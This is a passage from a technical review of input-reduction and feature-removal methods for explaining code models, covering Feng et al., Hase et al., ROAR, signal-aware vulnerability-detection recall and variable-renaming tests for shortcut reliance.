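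In 2021, Rabin and colleagues wrote that the models' confidence stayed almost the same even after they removed 90% of the tokens. The later figures show that confidence often changed considerably during the reduction. If reliance means that the output depends on a token, the models relied on some of the tokens that the search removed. However, the search made most of these deletions in programs that had already lost other tokens, so the same deletion might have had a different effect in the full program.

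### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

The second assumption is that a model handles fragments the way it handles complete inputs. The best-known evidence against this comes from ordinary text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used the gradient to estimate each word's importance, then repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They also tried removing other low-ranked words to find the shortest input that kept the answer.

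One of their models answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the correct answer with a probability of 0.78. Reducing the question to the word "did" raised that probability to 0.91. The model could still find the answer in the unchanged paragraph, but the remaining word didn't indicate what information was wanted.

Another question was where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named the practice sites of two teams. The reduction removed "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable, but the model kept giving the right answer with a probability of about 0.9.

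Feng and colleagues also asked people to answer from the reduced inputs for three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and in VQA, about an image. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| | SQuAD | VQA | SNLI, second sentence follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's score on full inputs | 80.6 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
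| People's score on reduced inputs | 31.7 | 40.6 | 27.7 |
| Average words left (SNLI: all classes) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Average words left after fine-tuning | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| People's score on reduced inputs after fine-tuning | 51.6 | 51.9 | 32.4 |

People's accuracy fell less on the other two SNLI classes, by 3 and 16 points. When people had to choose between a reduced input and one with the same number of randomly chosen words, in most cases they picked each about equally often.

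Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training rewards a model for confident answers on real examples but does not train it to be uncertain about fragments. They therefore fine-tuned each model to be uncertain on its own reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than one point, but the reductions became longer, as the last two rows of the table show. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a probability of 0.52.

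The fine-tuning result is the most important one for interpreting reduced programs. Two versions of a model that did equally well on complete questions left quite different fragments, so a fragment partly reflects how the model responds to fragments. (The two versions might also use different words in complete questions, which equal accuracy wouldn't reveal.)

When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time, so the fragments were not just quirks of a single model. Both models had presumably learned the same regularities in the dataset, where the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer.

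Reduced programs often make more sense than "did". A programmer could guess the method's name from `s.onCreate();`, and `void f(String args) { }` resembles a `main` method. This makes it more plausible that the model used these tokens in the full program, but doesn't prove it, because `log("Add item;");` would also seem a sensible reason to predict `addItem` even if the model hadn't used it.

### Why unfamiliar inputs also distort removal tests

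Removal tests have the same problem because they run the model on inputs with tokens missing. A common objection is that one can't tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input looked strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this objection is too weak, because for a particular trained model, removing the tokens undoubtedly caused the output to change.

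Their own objection is that the size of the change depends on things other than what the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test replaces each word with a special "mask" token. That token never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on its random initial weights and the settings of the training run, and so does every importance score computed from that output. But people expect such a score to show what the model learned about the word.

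As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also train the model on fragments. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

Training the model on fragments also changed the scores. For each SNLI input, a search tried up to about 1,000 random selections of tokens and kept the best. With the selected tokens, the normally trained model was on average 1.5 points more confident than with the full input, while the model trained on fragments was 15.4 points less confident. Many fragments therefore seem to be sufficient for the normally trained model only because it had never learned how to treat fragments. Sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets, so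 this can't explain every short reduction. Training on fragments also lowered comprehensiveness scores on all the datasets, by up to 24 points.

No comparable figures exist for SIVAND's models, but one could get them by training several copies of Code2Vec from different random starting points and reducing the same methods with each. If the copies make the same predictions for the full methods but the reductions leave different fragments, chance strongly influences what the reduction keeps.

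### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Rank the parts of every training and test input by their importance to the original model.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked parts from every input.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training data.
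4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test data. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

The new model was trained on inputs with missing parts, so they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant color. A network trained on normal images classified only 0.5% of the altered images correctly, compared with 76.7% of normal ones. A network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input, since the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

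They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked those four last. Removing features in ranked order should not lower accuracy until the 12 uninformative ones are gone, and with retraining it didn't. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good.

But ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, which, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is not the model that produced the ranking. The score therefore doesn't show what the original model relies on. Suppose the original model relies entirely on the first `cart`. After ROAR removes it, a new model learns to use the second, and accuracy stays the same. The score shows that the remaining data contains enough information to predict the name, and it would be the same whether or not the original model used the second `cart`. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several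 removal levels, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the evidence is gone.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a ranking with no information about the model can score better than a correct one. In its example, each input is two coin flips, and the correct label is the first flip. If a ranking correctly reports that a model uses the second flip, ROAR removes that flip and trains a new model, which can still read the label from the first. A fixed rule that always removes the first flip, without examining any model, scores better because the new model can only guess.

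They found the same effect in practice by blurring the importance maps of image models. Blurring can't add information about a model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because the pixels removed using blurred maps form connected areas. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing one random rectangle that covered half the image reduced accuracy to 28%, while removing half the pixels at random left it at 71%.

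A fixed rule that ranks the method signature first in every program could probably get a good ROAR score on code too, for any model. Removing signatures harmed retrained code-search models far more than removing a similar number of random tokens. The same reasoning applies to all pruning experiments that fine-tune on pruned code, since they measure what a model can learn to do without.

Wang and colleagues used a form of retraining that stays closer to the original model. They added programs resembling their fragments to the training data, retrained the model, and searched again for the smallest set of tokens that is both sufficient and necessary. The search almost always returned the same tokens as before. If unfamiliar input had determined the first result, the second should have differed. This is the best evidence that short explanations of code models are not just a product of unfamiliar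 inputs, though it applies to tokens that are both sufficient and necessary, not to the fragments that SIVAND leaves.

### The shortcut reading

Rabin and colleagues base their case for shortcuts partly on the Python function `modified_time(self, name)`, in which someone has passed `mtime` to a call where `name` belongs. The recurrent network and the Transformer both found the bug, and both still found it in a reduced version. The two reduced versions differ:

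- The recurrent network's version mainly keeps the call that receives `mtime`. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the combination is unlikely when `name` is so close by, and that this kind of network favors such local patterns.
- The Transformer's version keeps a later line that assigns a value to `mtime`. The assignment is out of place, since the function has already used the variable.

A programmer could give either reason. But according to Rabin and colleagues, a programmer would find the reduced versions much harder to read than the original, while the models did no worse on them. The researchers infer that the models respond to small patterns and depend very little on whether the function as a whole makes sense.

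They don't regard this as a failure to learn, because the patterns are real and numerous, and a model has to discover them among millions of functions. They suspect that training on a single task encourages shortcuts. Training on many tasks at once might prevent them, although the same shortcut could be useful for several tasks.

The claim that the models are indifferent to the function as a whole is well supported, because the experiment directly tested how they treat fragments. The explanations given for each model are more speculative. SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of every variable, so the two explanations depend on a few remaining brackets, names and operators. The search might also have deleted one pattern and kept the other only because of the order in which it tried them.

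Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their method extracts parts of the input but leaves the user to work out what they mean, and that it works best when the evidence is concentrated in a few unrelated places. If a model used the number of lines in a program, for example, the method might fail to shrink the program much, or might leave a fragment from which nobody could guess the reason for the prediction. They also note that only a user study could show whether reduced programs help developers understand a model.

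### Checking whether the vulnerability is still there

Suneja and colleagues checked whether each reduced function still contained the original vulnerability, so they could test for shortcuts without interpreting the fragments. If the vulnerability was gone and the model still flagged the function, they had found a false alarm.

In one example, a function copies 11 characters into an array with room for ten. A convolutional network correctly flagged it, but also flagged the reduced version, in which the copying loop was empty. The reduced version still had the two arrays of different sizes, so the network may have been responding to that mismatch, which often accompanies this kind of bug.

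The usual recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags. "Signal-aware" recall counts only the detections that pass this check. The table compares the two, giving the range of each across a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network.

| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Detections that still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI, generated programs | 95–100% | 58–63% | 61–63% |
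| Juliet, artificial test cases | 99–100% | 76–77% | 77% |
| Functions from five GitHub projects | 55–70% | 46–61% | 84–87% |

The drop to around 60% that Suneja and colleagues emphasize occurred only on the generated programs. On real code, most detections passed the check, but the models' accuracy there was only 57% to 60%, so the higher pass rate doesn't show that they understood real code better. On the two artificial datasets, the three models passed the check on almost the same functions despite their very different designs, which suggests that they had all learned the same peculiarities of the data.

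These figures have no chance level for comparison. The reductions removed about 40% to 45% of an average function. If random reductions of the same size left the vulnerability in place 80% of the time, we would learn little about the model from a result of 85%.

Suneja and colleagues describe their score as an upper bound, because an even shorter version might lack the vulnerability when the 1-minimal one contains it. But redundancy can also make the score too low. A model might respond to both the faulty copying and the mismatched arrays. If the search deletes the copying first, the detection no longer counts, although the model may have used the bug in the full function. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the models flag safe code, but weaker evidence that they ignored the vulnerability in the original.

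A smaller edit to a nearly complete program is easier to interpret. In another of their examples, a program writes to position 78 of an array with only 69 elements. Changing `if (b < a)` to `if (b)` doesn't affect the bug, but it made a graph network with an F1 score of 99 stop flagging the program. The model's output therefore depended on tokens that didn't affect whether the code was safe.

### Renaming the tokens that reductions keep

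In 2022, Rabin and colleagues used natural-looking programs to test the results of reduction. They took methods with one of ten common names, such as `main` and `equals`, that Code2Vec and Code2Seq had named correctly. A token counted as "key" for a name if it appeared in at least half of the reduced programs with that name. They then renamed one variable at a time to `var` throughout the full programs and checked whether the prediction changed. Because the renamed programs are complete and behave as before, this test avoids most of the problem with unfamiliar input.

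Renaming a key variable changed the prediction in 15% to 38% of cases, compared with 11% to 14% for variables in general. The general group includes the key variables, so this comparison understates the difference between key variables and the others. The third column of the table shows the result of subtracting the key renamings from the general group, assuming that the group includes all of them.

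| Reducer and model | Key variable, full program | Other variable, full program | Any variable, reduced program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta debugging, Code2Vec | 14.8% | 6.6% | 30.9% |
| Delta debugging, Code2Seq | 19.2% | 2.3% | 50.2% |
| Tree-based, Code2Vec | 18.1% | 6.6% | 46.6% |
| Tree-based, Code2Seq | 37.9% | 2.9% | 65.0% |

On this calculation, renaming a key variable was two to three times as likely to change Code2Vec's prediction as renaming another variable, and eight to thirteen times as likely to change Code2Seq's. This result is the strongest support for treating reductions as evidence of reliance, because the test renames variables in full programs and compares the effect of renaming key variables with that of renaming other variables.

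Even so, at least 62% of the key renamings did not change the prediction. In those programs the variable wasn't necessary, though its name may still have affected the probability. The most quoted figure, 65%, comes from programs that had already been cut to the minimum. Those programs have no redundant evidence left, so almost any change is likely to affect the prediction.

The test covers only variables, so it doesn't show whether the models rely on key tokens such as `void`, `super` or the `onCreate` in a call. Key variables may also occur more often in a program than other variables, so renaming one may change more tokens. Names like `args` and `savedInstanceState` are common in methods called `main` and `onCreate`, so a list of the most frequent variables for each method name might have found the same weak points without any reductions.

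### Larger language models

The experiments above used small models, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 about larger ones is mostly indirect. GPT-4o did almost as well on the matching task after LeanCode removed half of the code tokens, but that pruning stopped at a fixed percentage. A prediction-preserving reduction would have continued until the answer changed, and might have left a few tokens or most of the function.

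Larger models don't succeed with every fragment, as the completion test with LLMLingua-2 showed. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B completed some lines correctly without the file. For those lines, a reduction could delete the whole file and keep the prediction, so it wouldn't show what the model uses when the file is there.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models became steadily less certain of their answers as the number of distracting passages rose from zero to ten. The tests did not involve code, but they suggest that larger models, like the small ones, can respond to parts of the input that the answer doesn't require.

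### Which check each claim needs

A reduction alone establishes that the remaining tokens are sufficient for one model and one input. Stronger claims need further experiments:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The model needs these tokens | Delete them together from the full program |
| The model relies on these tokens | Replace them in the full program, and compare with replacing similar tokens |
| The model uses a shortcut | Use complete programs in which the suspected cue and the correct answer disagree |
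| The model computes its answer in a particular way | Change the vectors inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted |

In the Android `onCreate` method, one could replace `super.onCreate` with `super.onPause` and leave everything else unchanged. If Code2Vec then predicted `onPause`, it would clearly rely on the call. That alone wouldn't make the call a shortcut, since a programmer would use the same evidence and usually be right. To test for a shortcut, one could use methods that call `onCreate` on another object but have a different name. A model that merely looks for the name in the body would get these wrong.

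The two explanations of the `mtime` bug also lead to different predictions. If the Transformer responds to the late assignment, moving that line above the faulty call should make the model less likely to report a bug, even though `mtime` would still be the wrong variable. The move should affect the recurrent network less if that network responds mainly to the call and the code around it.

Even a clear result would not show how either network detects the pattern. To find out, one could run the Transformer on both versions of the function and copy the vectors at the position of `mtime` from one run into the other, one layer at a time. If copying them at a certain layer switched the answer, the information about the order of the two lines would have reached that position by that layer.
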